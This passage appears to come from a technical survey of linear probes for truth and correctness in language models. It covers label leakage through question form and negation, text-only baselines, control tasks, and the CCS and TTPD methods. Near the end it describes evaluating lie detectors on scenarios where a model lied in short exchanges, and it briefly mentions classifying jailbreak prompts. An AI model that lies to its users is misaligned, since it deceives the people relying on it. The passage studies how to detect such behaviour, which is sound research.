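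On HotpotQA without comparisons, the 8B probe's accuracy was only 0.28 points higher than sBERT's (76.31% against 76.03%). LLaMA got 71% of these questions wrong, so a classifier that always predicts "wrong" would be right 71% of the time. AUROC is more informative here, but someone using the probe with a single cut-off would gain almost nothing over a classifier that sees only the question.

Question form also affects scores based on a model's confidence in its own answer. Seo and colleagues tested a score based on the probabilities that LLaMA gave its most likely first words. They argued that a single number can hold little information about the question, but the score's AUROC fell from 74.88 to 68.82 when the comparison questions were removed. One plausible reason is that a question with only two possible answers tends to produce a confident first word.

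### Probes trained only on open questions

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used only open questions, with no multiple choice, so that lucky guesses would not distort the labels. This also avoided the polar shortcut. The probe's direction was the difference between the mean activations for correctly and wrongly answered questions, taken at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer. The paper trained these probes for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using about 48,000 questions from TriviaQA.

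Open questions still differ in how easy they are to guess. A guess at a country is more likely to be right than a guess at a birth year, so form could still help predict the label in TriviaQA, which mixes many kinds of question. Two of the test sets avoid this by using a single template each. One asks only which country a city is in, and the other only what year a notable person was born. Form therefore can't contribute to the AUROC on either set.

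Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained classifiers on vectors of the question text from an OpenAI embedding model, which have no access to the probed model. The ranges cover all six models, and all training was on TriviaQA:

| Test questions | Probe | Text, logistic regression | Text, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.83–0.90 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.61–0.67 |
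| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.52–0.62 |

The decision trees beat the probe on TriviaQA for every model. The probe beat both text classifiers on cities and birth years for every model, which is good evidence that it had learned something other than question form. It usually beat them on a set about Olympic medals too, but not for Qwen 2.5 7B.

This study controls the form of its questions well, but not their difficulty. A probe that detects how well known a city is would do well on the city questions, and so might a text classifier trained on them. The text classifiers in the table were trained only on TriviaQA, so they may have done poorly on cities because they learned rules specific to trivia, rather than because the text of a city question is a poor predictor of its difficulty. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suspect that some directions reflect cues specific to a dataset,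 because the directions they found on the smaller sets were mostly at right angles to one another.

Two papers from 2026 support the caution. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a correctness probe beat the best prompt-based baseline by 2.4 percentage points over all questions, but scored 2.5 points below it on questions about obscure subjects. Both differences are within the noise between test folds. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found that question features predicted success about as well as the model's activations did across questions, but that the activations still carried a signal when comparing two answers to the same question. The same-question comparison is the cleanest of these designs because form, topic and difficulty are identical for both answers.

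### When "yes" is usually right

The 16,000 questions in BoolQ come from people who typed them into Google without knowing the answer. In the training set, 62.31% of the answers are "yes". Clark and colleagues found a higher share, 80%, both in QuAC, a set of conversational questions, and among the yes/no questions they extracted from MS MARCO, a set of questions with free-form answers.

The obvious way to turn such questions into training data for a truth probe, attaching both answers to each one, still leaks the label if "yes" is the right answer more often than "no". "Is Paris in France? Yes" is labeled true and "Is Paris in France? No" is labeled false, so the set has as many true items as false ones and "yes" occurs as often as "no". But if 62% of the right answers are "yes", the rule "*yes*, so true" is right 62% of the time, and with MS MARCO's questions it would be right 80% of the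 time. To prevent this, the set needs as many questions with the right answer "yes" as with the right answer "no". In BoolQ's training set, that means dropping about 2,300 of the roughly 5,900 "yes" questions.

There is also a way to cancel the answer word in the activations. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method that looks for a truth direction without any labels, using questions answered both ways. The two versions of a question differ in their last word as well as in their truth, and the method has to avoid finding the word. So it first normalizes the "yes" items and the "no" items separately:

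x̃ = (x − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations in the item's own group. If "yes" shifts every activation by the same vector, that vector is part of the group's mean, and subtracting the mean removes it. The step needs no truth labels, so it can be used before training an ordinary probe too.

Subtracting the average over all "yes" items removes only what those items have in common. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that once the answer word is gone, the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge. If a dataset also links "yes" to truth for some kinds of question but not others, subtracting a single average does not remove that link.

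In BoolQ, the type of question weakly predicts the label. Clark and colleagues sorted 200 of its questions by type and found that the answer was "yes" for 74% of those that asked whether an event had happened, but for only 55% of those that asked about definitions. They considered the link too weak to matter, since "yes" is the better guess for every type. Knowing the type therefore doesn't improve accuracy, but it does raise AUROC slightly, from 0.5 to 0.56 when the 200 questions are ranked by the "yes" rate of their type. BERT trained on the questions alone reached 64.48% accuracy, only 2.3 points more than always answering "yes".

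### Pairing each question with opposite answers

The first version of VQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, had a much larger leak of this kind. People wrote the questions while looking at the photographs and rarely asked about a clock tower unless there was one. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "yes" was right for 98% of questions starting with "Is there a clock", and that always answering "yes" to questions starting with "Do you see a" scored 87%. The answer was "no" for 69% of questions starting with "Is the man standing". Balancing "yes" and "no" over the whole dataset would not have removed these patterns.

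They therefore balanced each question individually. For every picture and question, they showed a paid worker the 24 most similar pictures and asked for one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new picture. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had already done this for yes/no questions about clip art scenes, which can be edited until the answer changes. The symmetric test set for FEVER later applied the same idea to claims and evidence.

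Existing systems were much less accurate on the new pairs. The winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, trained on the old data, fell from 81.2% to 70.4% on yes/no questions. Training it on an equal amount of balanced data raised its accuracy to 74.9%. The pairs also allowed a stricter test, which was whether a system answered correctly for both pictures. Another system, trained on the old data, did so in 13.5% of pairs and gave the same answer to both pictures in 59.9%. With balanced training, these figures were 17.7% and 49.4%.

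Some of the leak survived. Workers could find no suitable second picture for 22% of the questions, and for about 9% the ten people ended up giving the original answer again. On the yes/no questions of the new dataset, a system that never saw the picture still scored 67.0%, compared with 61.2% for always answering "yes". (The scoring gives credit for an answer that only a few of the ten people gave, so a constant answer can score above 50% even on an even split.)

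Questions about general knowledge have no picture to swap, and the answer to "Is Paris in France?" is fixed. The nearest equivalent is to change one content word, pairing that question with "Is Paris in Spain?", which has the same opening and the opposite answer.

### Models that lean toward "no"

When models guess the answer to a yes/no question, they do not choose "yes" and "no" equally often. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models lean toward "no" when they lack the relevant knowledge. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that rewording neutral choices between A and B as English yes/no questions raised the number of responses equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), however, reports that some current models are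 strongly biased toward "yes" and others toward "no".

Such a lean creates a leak in correctness labels even if "yes" and "no" are right equally often. Take 100 polar questions, half with the answer "yes", and a model that knows 40% of the answers and says "no" to everything else:

| Model's answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 20 | 0 |
| "No" | 50 | 30 |

Every "yes" answer is right, but only 63% of the "no" answers are. A probe that detects only which word the model chose would have an AUROC of 0.64. Reading the activation before the answer appears may not prevent this, since the model computes its first word from the activation at the last prompt token.

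The bias is easy to miss in the overall success rate, which is 70% here. *Benchmarking LLM Competence* computes accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is "yes" and those whose right answer is "no", and takes the lower of the two. Here the two accuracies are 40% and 100%, and the lower one equals the share of facts that the model knows. For a probe, the corresponding check is to compute the AUROC separately for the questions the model answered "yes" and those it answered "no". In this example, the "yes" group has no AUROC because it contains no wrong answers.

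## Measuring the leak with classifiers that see only words

Researchers measure how well a dataset's wording predicts its labels by training a text-only baseline, a classifier that receives the text of each item but no activations from the probed model. A probe has to score higher than this baseline.

### Counting before training

The cheapest check is a table of the labels against the wording features that are most likely to leak. For statements, that means negation, including phrases such as "failed to" that a search for "not" would miss. For questions, it also means the question's form and first word. One audit of TruthfulQA worked with just six features. Take 100 true and 100 false items:

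| Question form and negation | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Polar, with a negation word | 10 | 25 |
| Polar, without | 30 | 25 |
| Open, with a negation word | 40 | 10 |
| Open, without | 20 | 40 |

Negation occurs in 50 true items and 35 false ones, so a rule based on negation alone is right 57.5% of the time. A rule based on question form alone is right 55% of the time. A rule that picks the more common label in each row gets 25 + 30 + 40 + 40 = 135 of the 200 items right, or 67.5%. This is 17.5 points above chance, compared with 7.5 points for negation alone, so checking the two features separately would miss more than half of the leak.

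This rule is scored on the same items it was fitted to, so it overstates the leak when the table has many rows and few items. The table also includes only the features someone thought to count. Trained classifiers scored on held-out items address both problems.

### Baselines of rising strength

The simplest trained baseline turns each text into a list of word counts, one for each word in the vocabulary, and fits a logistic regression to the lists. The most common version weights the counts by TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, which gives rare words more influence. In its simplest form, word w in text d gets the value

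tfidf(w, d) = n(w, d) · ln(N / N_w),

where n(w, d) is the number of times w occurs in d, N is the number of texts, and N_w is the number of texts that contain w. In a set of 1,000 statements, "France" might occur in 10 and "not" in 500. Each occurrence of "France" then counts for ln 100 ≈ 4.6, and each "not" for ln 2 ≈ 0.7.

This weighting is better for detecting topics than negation. To give "not" as much influence as "France", the logistic regression has to learn a weight more than six times as large, and the usual penalty on large weights discourages that. Most software adds constants that reduce the effect, but plain counts are still worth running alongside TF-IDF.

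Stronger baselines use pairs of adjacent words, or sequences of three to five characters, which can capture "n't" and word endings. The strongest usually use a sentence embedding, a vector that a separate language model computes for the whole text.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes to tell unsafe requests from safe ones on XSTest, whose two classes contain the same alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"). The probes on four models had AUROCs between 0.878 and 0.931.

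| What the baseline uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Length of the prompt | 0.508 |
| Words | 0.679 |
| Words and word pairs | 0.680 |
| Sequences of 3 to 5 characters | 0.728 |

The probes would seem to add about 0.4 if compared with prompt length alone, but they add 0.15 to 0.20 over the best of the four baselines.

### Keeping each fact in one fold

Test items for the probe and the baselines should be split by fact rather than at random. All items about the same fact should go into the same fold, the portion of the data held out together.

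A random split can distort the text-only baseline in either direction. If "Paris is in France" is in the training data and "Paris lies in France" is in the test data, a classifier can get the second right by remembering the first, which raises the baseline. Negated statements can lower it. For example, four statements can say that Paris is, or is not, in France or Spain. Each differs by one word from two of the others, and both of those have the opposite label. If three of the four are in the training data, a classifier that counts words will tend to get the fourth wrong. This can push the baseline below 50% and exaggerate the probe's lead. Garg does not use a text-only score as a reference point if it is well below chance.

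The groups sometimes need to cover more than one fact. Tsatsos put each type of safe prompt in the same fold as the unsafe prompts written with the same alarming words, so that no classifier could learn those words in training and then be tested on them.

### Shuffled labels

The next check is to shuffle the training labels and rerun the whole procedure. The classifier then has nothing to learn, so its score should fall to chance. If it doesn't, the procedure has a flaw, such as copies of test items in the training data.

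*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) gives a full set of such comparisons for probes that tell ten emotions apart in descriptions:

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the model's initial word vectors | 54.5% |
| TF-IDF | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The probe on layer 11 is 53 points above the shuffled control but only 9 points above TF-IDF. The 53-point gap mostly reflects label information in the words themselves, so only the comparison with TF-IDF helps show what the model adds.

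Repeating the shuffle many times shows how high a score can get by luck. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, trained a probe to predict whether irrelevant details in a physics problem would lower a model's confidence in the right answer. When they held out a whole area of physics at a time, the AUROC was 0.750, but shuffled labels did at least as well about 37% of the time.

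### The margin and its interval

The last step is to report how far the probe beats the best baseline, with an interval around the difference. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a TF-IDF classifier and a baseline that always guesses the most common label. That is a sensible minimum, but a probe could meet it by beating both baselines by only a tenth of a point.

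Mishra and colleagues compute the interval with a paired bootstrap. Their data consist of 135 families of four prompts, each family built from one problem. They draw 135 families at random with replacement, score both classifiers on that draw, and record the difference in scores. After 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Scoring both classifiers on the same draw accounts for their tendency to fail on the same hard items, which separate intervals would not. Drawing whole families matters because the four prompts built from one problem are not independent.

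The probe's AUROC was 0.760 and TF-IDF's was 0.651, a difference of 0.11. Another baseline, which used the model's uncertainty about its next word, reached 0.727. The probe scored 0.033 higher than this baseline, with an interval from −0.074 to +0.141, so it is unclear which is better.

TF-IDF is the right comparison for checking whether the wording leaks the label, because the uncertainty baseline uses the model's output and can't measure that leak. To justify reading activations, however, a probe has to outperform the uncertainty baseline.

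The probe's score was also the best of 28 layers, which inflates it slightly. Choosing the layer on separate validation data avoids this.

### Tasks on which words do well

How much the words give away varies greatly from task to task. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, compared TF-IDF with probes on four tasks. Besides an ordinary test, they used one without any text containing one of TF-IDF's 50 most predictive words, and one in which the two classes had similar vocabularies. The table gives AUROCs:

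| Task | Classifier | Ordinary test | Without top 50 words | Similar vocabularies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | TF-IDF | 0.982 | – | 0.828 |
| | Probe | 0.934 | – | 0.778 |
| Toxicity | TF-IDF | 0.904 | 0.751 | 0.706 |
| | Probe | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.852 |
| Moderation | TF-IDF | 0.867 | 0.784 | 0.725 |
| | Probe | 0.836 | 0.907 | 0.767 |
| Sentiment | TF-IDF | 0.845 | 0.702 | 0.831 |
| | Probe | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.969 |

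Jailbreaking prompts, which try to get a model to ignore its rules, are so formulaic that every one in the test set contained at least one of the top 50 words. Excluding prompts with those words therefore left no jailbreaks to test on. Lee and Kondor had trained the probes in the table on one model and transferred them to a smaller one without new labels, which put the probes at a disadvantage. But even on its original model, the jailbreaking probe scored 0.974, no better than TF-IDF.

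The probe's lead in the ordinary test is largest on sentiment. Lee and Kondor attribute this to meaning that depends on how words combine. For example, "not bad" is positive, although a word counter may treat both words as negative. The scores alone don't prove that negation causes the gap, but the explanation is plausible and also applies to truth.

One of the two harder tests removes the texts that contain TF-IDF's most predictive words, which is bound to lower TF-IDF's score more than a probe's. The other, matching the vocabularies, is fairer, but it can't have removed every clue, since TF-IDF still scored between 0.706 and 0.831.

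On some tasks, activations add nothing useful to the words. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), TF-IDF predicted the strength of the evidence for a medical claim better than activations did. Adding activations to the words lowered the classifier's score by 5.6 points on average and raised it for none of the 22 models.

In other cases the activations clearly add something. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, classified passages of a model's reasoning into eight kinds of step, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic. For Qwen3-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.849 for the better of two word-count classifiers. A baseline that used only the passage's position in the reasoning reached 0.718. Features other than words can therefore leak a label too, and answer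 length is an obvious one to check in a question dataset.

For truth itself, Garg trained a text classifier on Marks and Tegmark's affirmative and negated statements about cities and tested it on negated statements about Spanish words. It scored 0.50, while published probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99 on that test. This baseline was easy to beat because every test statement is negated, so negation cannot separate true from false, and training on cities gives a text classifier no information about Spanish vocabulary. The result rules out a shortcut based on "not" in that test, but it does not measure how well wording predicts truth within either dataset.

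### *Structured but Silent*

The same probe can score quite differently on an ordinary test and on a test with misleading wording. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) ran both tests in *Structured but Silent*. Their probes predict whether a request to an AI assistant requires outside information, whether it requires processing such as arithmetic or comparison, and whether it changes anything in the world, as a booking does. A prediction counts as correct only if all three parts are right, so guessing scores 12.5%.

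The training set has 1,600 requests, 200 for each of the eight combinations. Half of the requests come in groups of eight. Each group covers a single situation and has one request per combination, so the topic doesn't predict the label. The other half come mostly from existing benchmarks. In that half, some combinations come from particular sources with their own style, so style could still leak the label.

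For each part of the label, Choo and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the end of the prompt, and used validation data to choose the layers. They trained three text-only baselines on the same requests. The main test has 920 requests, including 400 from five subject areas they kept out of the scenario-based training data and 200 from other benchmarks.

For the second test, they had GPT-5 write requests whose wording suggests the wrong label. In one, the user says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The answer is in the request, but the title suggests that the assistant must look up live data. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the requests for ambiguity and labeled them without seeing the intended labels, and 220 requests passed.

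| Classifier | Main test | Misleading wording | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.02% | 60.45% | 33.57 |
| TF-IDF, words and word pairs | 83.26% | 38.64% | 44.62 |
| The same plus character sequences | 85.98% | 35.91% | 50.07 |
| Sentence embeddings (E5) | 84.13% | 37.27% | 46.86 |

The probe leads the best baseline by 8 points on the main test and by 22 on the misleading one. The misleading test has 220 requests, so each score on it is uncertain by 6 or 7 points either way, and chance does not explain the 22-point lead. A linear probe can therefore get information from the activations that these three baselines don't get from the text. Probes on three other models did about as well, scoring between 58% and 62% on the misleading requests.

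The probe's drop in accuracy on misleadingly worded requests matters as much as its lead over the word counters. If the probe detected only what a request requires, it would not lose more than a third of its accuracy when the wording is misleading. It may have learned some of the same cues as the word counters. Or the wording may have misled Llama, in which case the probe correctly read a wrong internal state. The misleading requests may also be harder for other reasons, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

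Scoring each part of the label separately helps a little. On requests with misleading cues about processing, TF-IDF got the processing part right 44% of the time, worse than a coin toss, so the cues worked as intended. The probe got it right 67% of the time, down from 97% on the main test. On requests with misleading cues about changing the world, the probe still scored 97%. That part of the label depends by definition on the request's verbs ("book" rather than "find"), so it is appropriate for a classifier to rely on wording there.

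A lead of 22 points is also less impressive than it sounds, because the baseline left more room for improvement. Garg suggests dividing the probe's lead by the distance between the baseline and the best possible score, which he calls the headroom. If 100% is possible on both tests, the probe's lead is 57% of the headroom on the main test and 36% on the test with misleading wording.

The paper's title refers to a different comparison. Choo and colleagues described the categories to Llama, gave it four examples, and asked it to classify the main test requests itself. It scored 68%. The information was in the activations, but the model's answers did not reliably reflect it. The comparison favors the probe, which was trained on 1,600 examples.

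### Control tasks and selectivity

An older check that also uses random labels is easy to mistake for a test of leaks. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) wanted to know whether a probe finds grammar in a model's activations or learns the task by itself. Their probes labeled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or adjective.

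The control task assigns each distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. If "cat" gets the adverb label, it is labeled an adverb in every sentence. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to identify each word and memorize its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
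|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes perform about equally well on the real task, but the larger network can memorize nearly any labeling of the words. Its 97.3% is therefore weaker evidence about the model, which is one reason to prefer linear probes. The results come from ELMo, a 2018 language model, but the argument does not depend on which model is probed.

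Selectivity does not reveal a negation leak. Suppose that 95% of the false statements in a dataset about cities contain "not" and 5% of the true ones do. A probe that detects only "not" scores 95%. The closest equivalent of a control task gives each city a random label, and the same probe scores about 50% on those labels. Its selectivity is 45 points, close to the maximum of 50, although it has learned nothing about truth.

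A control task with random labels can't detect the leak, because random labels break every link between wording and truth. The task measures how much a probe can memorize, but a probe can learn a rule about one word with almost no memorization. Shuffling the original labels also breaks these links. It can expose errors in the procedure, but the score falls to chance whether or not the original labels leaked.

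*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions even the narrower use of control tasks. It tested a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which suggested low selectivity, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper explains this by arguing that control-task accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe, because memorizing a label for each word requires knowing which word it is, and the activations supply that information.

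### Reading high and low baseline scores

A high score from a text-only baseline shows that the text predicts the label, but the score may come from factual knowledge in the baseline instead of a leak. A sentence encoder may contain some of that knowledge, which was also a weakness of Seo and colleagues' comparison. Word counts contain none, so a leak is the more likely explanation when they predict the label as well as the encoder does. Another way to separate the two explanations is to compare pretrained word vectors with random ones, as Schuster and colleagues did on FEVER.

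A high score from a words-only classifier also does not show that a particular probe uses the leak. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes this point about models that judge other models' errors. It tests whether they use a cue by changing only that cue in the text and leaving the error the same.

Low scores are easier to misread, because a baseline can fail for lack of data. In Lee and Kondor's toxicity task, TF-IDF scored 0.668 with 25 labeled examples, 0.836 with 500, and 0.904 with about 5,000. Truth datasets often have only a few hundred statements. Training the baseline on the same statements as the probe makes the comparison fair, but a low score is then only weak evidence that the dataset has no leak. If a program generates the statements, it can generate thousands more to train the baseline.

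More data does not help if the baseline can't represent the pattern. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows this by adding a code word to every premise and every hypothesis in SNLI. Each code word occurs equally often with all three labels, but each pair of code words identifies the label. A classifier that sees both sentences can therefore label every example correctly, while one that sees only the premise or only the hypothesis can't use the code.

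They also found a natural example. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. One of these was "The young boy is crying", which the classifier correctly labeled "contradiction" when it was also given the word "camera", apparently because children in the training captions tend to smile at cameras.

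Negation can also keep a word-count classifier from detecting a leak. Suppose a program fills the false affirmative statements with countries from a list that never supplies a right answer, and builds the negated statements from the same pairs of city and country. The country then shows whether the pair is correct. As with the four Paris statements, a logistic regression on word counts scores 50% on a balanced set, but a rule that combines the country with "not" is always right. The language model's layers can combine the two clues, and a linear probe may then find the result in the activations.

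Lee and Kondor tested an artificial version of this problem, in which the label depended on whether two features agreed. A linear classifier scored 50.1%, and one that could also multiply features scored 100%. For a truth dataset, a simpler remedy is to train the baseline separately on the affirmative and the negated statements. Within each group, the country alone predicts the label, so the baseline can detect the leak.

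A low score is also uninformative if someone has used the same baseline to filter the dataset. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for examples of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations and found that it relied on telltale words such as "minor" and "trivial". They changed how they generated the examples and used a word-count classifier to remove those dominated by such words. This is a reasonable way to improve a training set, but Feng and colleagues warn that it may leave a dataset just hard enough to defeat the filter. They cite SWAG, a set of multiple-choice questions filtered against simpler classifiers, which BERT then solved easily. A dataset filtered with word counts therefore needs to be checked with a different kind of baseline, such as one that uses character sequences or can combine features.

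## Why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones

A dataset with only affirmative statements can't leak the label through negation, but a probe trained on it can still fail on negated statements. The probe may detect whether a statement's subject and attribute match, which is equivalent to truth in affirmative statements but the opposite of truth in negated ones. It would then classify every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly.

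A text-only baseline does not reveal this failure. Garg's text classifier did no better than guessing on Marks and Tegmark's affirmative statements about cities. Yet when Poulis and colleagues trained probes on those statements, the probes on several layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct mislabeled nearly all the negated versions.

### What an AUROC near 0 means

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tested a direction fitted to affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements about other facts and 0.079 on negated ones.

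A direction unrelated to the truth of negated statements would have scored about 0.5. Reversing the sign of every score turns 0.079 into 0.921, so the direction separates true negated statements from false ones quite well, but in reverse order.

Results are commonly reported on affirmative and negated statements pooled together, which can hide a reversal. On all four Paris statements in equal numbers, a probe that detects match has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, the same as chance, because it ranks the affirmative statements perfectly and the negated ones exactly backwards.

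Reporting only accuracy can also mislead, because accuracy depends on the cut-off. Suppose a probe scores a statement +2 if its terms match and −2 otherwise, "not" lowers every score by 5, and any score above zero counts as true. False negated statements then score −3 and true ones −7. The probe classifies them all as false, so its accuracy is 50% if half of them are true, but its AUROC is 0 because every false statement scores higher than every true one.

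### The first tests on negated statements

The dispute began with *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), which tested two kinds of probe on LLaMA 30b, a now-obsolete model from early 2023.

Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks as probes on labeled statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes did well, which suggested that they had found something general, but nearly all the statements were affirmative.

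Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for three late layers of the 60-layer LLaMA, adding 10,000 statements about capitals to the training data. They then negated some statements about scientific facts and companies, for example by turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true.

| Test statements | Negated statements in training | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
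|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, affirmative | none | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Facts, negated | none | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Facts, negated | about companies | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies, affirmative | none | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Companies, negated | none | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Companies, negated | about facts | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

When the training data contained no negated statements, five of the six scores on negated statements were below 50%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. One candidate they list is "true and contains no negation". This fits the scores poorly, because a probe that learned it would call every negated statement false and score about 50%. Scores below 50% suggest that the probes tracked match, meaning whether the terms in a statement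 belong together, regardless of negation.

The reversal was only partial. A probe that detected match equally well with and without "not" would have been right on the negated facts only where it had been wrong on the affirmative ones, giving an accuracy of 17% to 19%. The actual accuracy was about 40%. The probes may have combined match with something else, or "not" may have shifted their outputs relative to the cut-off. Accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

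The attempt to fix the problem was also weaker than it looks. For the test on negated facts, Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements about companies to some 16,000 affirmative ones, so only about 3% of the training data was negated. A probe can get all the negated statements wrong and still classify about 97% of the training data correctly. The result shows that adding a few negated statements is not enough, but it leaves open how well a probe trained on a balanced set would do. Levinstein and Herrmann expected more negated examples to produce better probes.

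The second kind of probe needs no labels. It is the method from *Discovering Latent Knowledge*, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It takes pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, and trains a probe whose outputs, p⁺ for the affirmative statement and p⁻ for the negated one, minimize

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second pushes one of the outputs toward zero, so that the probe can't output 0.5 for everything. A probe that tracks truth can satisfy both conditions, but so can one that only detects negation. If it outputs 1 for every affirmative statement and 0 for every negated one, its loss is exactly zero.

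Levinstein and Herrmann's probes mostly learned to separate affirmative statements from negated ones. Their accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible because the method doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". On layer 60, the probe's average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones. On layer 56, the averages were 0.99 and 0.01. The layer 52 probe reduced the loss in some other way, and its accuracy was 50.2%.

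This happened even though they normalized the two groups separately, which is supposed to hide the grammatical form. But the probes that produced these figures were small neural networks, which can still distinguish the groups by how the activation values vary together.

### One direction for truth and one for match

A probe's failure on negated statements does not show that the model lacks a general representation of truth. As *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) points out, the representation may exist and the probe may have failed to find it. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained how this could happen with negation. They describe an activation a as

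a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction that separates true from false statements in the same way for both polarities. The vector t_P also separates them, but in the opposite direction when the statements are negated.

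The product τ·p is +1 if the statement has a match and −1 if it does not, so t_P is simply the direction that encodes match. The four Paris statements then differ from the average as follows:

| Statement | Difference from μ |
|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Spain. | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France. | −t_G + t_P |
| Paris is not in Spain. | t_G − t_P |

In the first two rows, t_G and t_P always occur together, and no amount of affirmative data can pull them apart. A probe that takes the difference of class means on such data gets w = 2(t_G + t_P). Going from a false negated statement to a true one changes the activation by 2(t_G − t_P), which changes the probe's score by

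2(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

The probe's performance on negated statements therefore depends on whether t_G or t_P is longer. If t_G is longer, the probe transfers. If t_P is longer, it scores true negated statements lower than false ones. If the two vectors are equally long, it can't separate true negated statements from false ones, and its AUROC should be around 0.5.

Vicidomini's measurements on Qwen2.5-1.5B fit this. The difference between true and false affirmative statements had a cosine of −0.415 with the same difference for negated statements, so the two pointed in partly opposite directions. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, this cosine makes t_P about 1.6 times as long as t_G, and the formula predicts the reversal that Vicidomini observed. Adding the two differences cancels t_P and leaves only t_G. The resulting direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated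 statements, compared with 0.079 for the affirmative direction. A training set with all four combinations in equal numbers cancels t_P in the same way.

Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the LLaMA and Gemma families. They turned the idea into a training method called TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction, whose steps *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) writes out:

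1. Subtract the mean activation from every activation.
2. Find a truth direction by least squares, using labeled statements of both polarities.
3. Find a polarity direction by training a logistic regression to predict whether a statement is negated.
4. Reduce each activation to two numbers, its projections on these two directions, and train a final logistic regression to predict truth from those two numbers.

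The polarity direction in step 3 encodes whether the statement contains a negation, whereas t_P encodes match. The final step uses the polarity direction to let the cut-off between true and false differ for affirmative and negated statements, which deals with the kind of shift that can leave a probe at 50% accuracy.

Bürger and colleagues trained TTPD only on simple labeled statements and report 94% accuracy at telling true statements of this kind from false ones. The harder test used 52 scenarios in which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct either lied or told the truth in a short exchange. In Bürger's summary of the first version, TTPD scored 95 ± 2% on these scenarios, compared with 79 ± 8% for ordinary logistic regression and 73 ± 12% for CCS. The presentation of the published version gives 93.8 ± 1.5% for TTPD. Each scenario is worth about two percentage points, so the lead over logistic regression is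 about eight scenarios.

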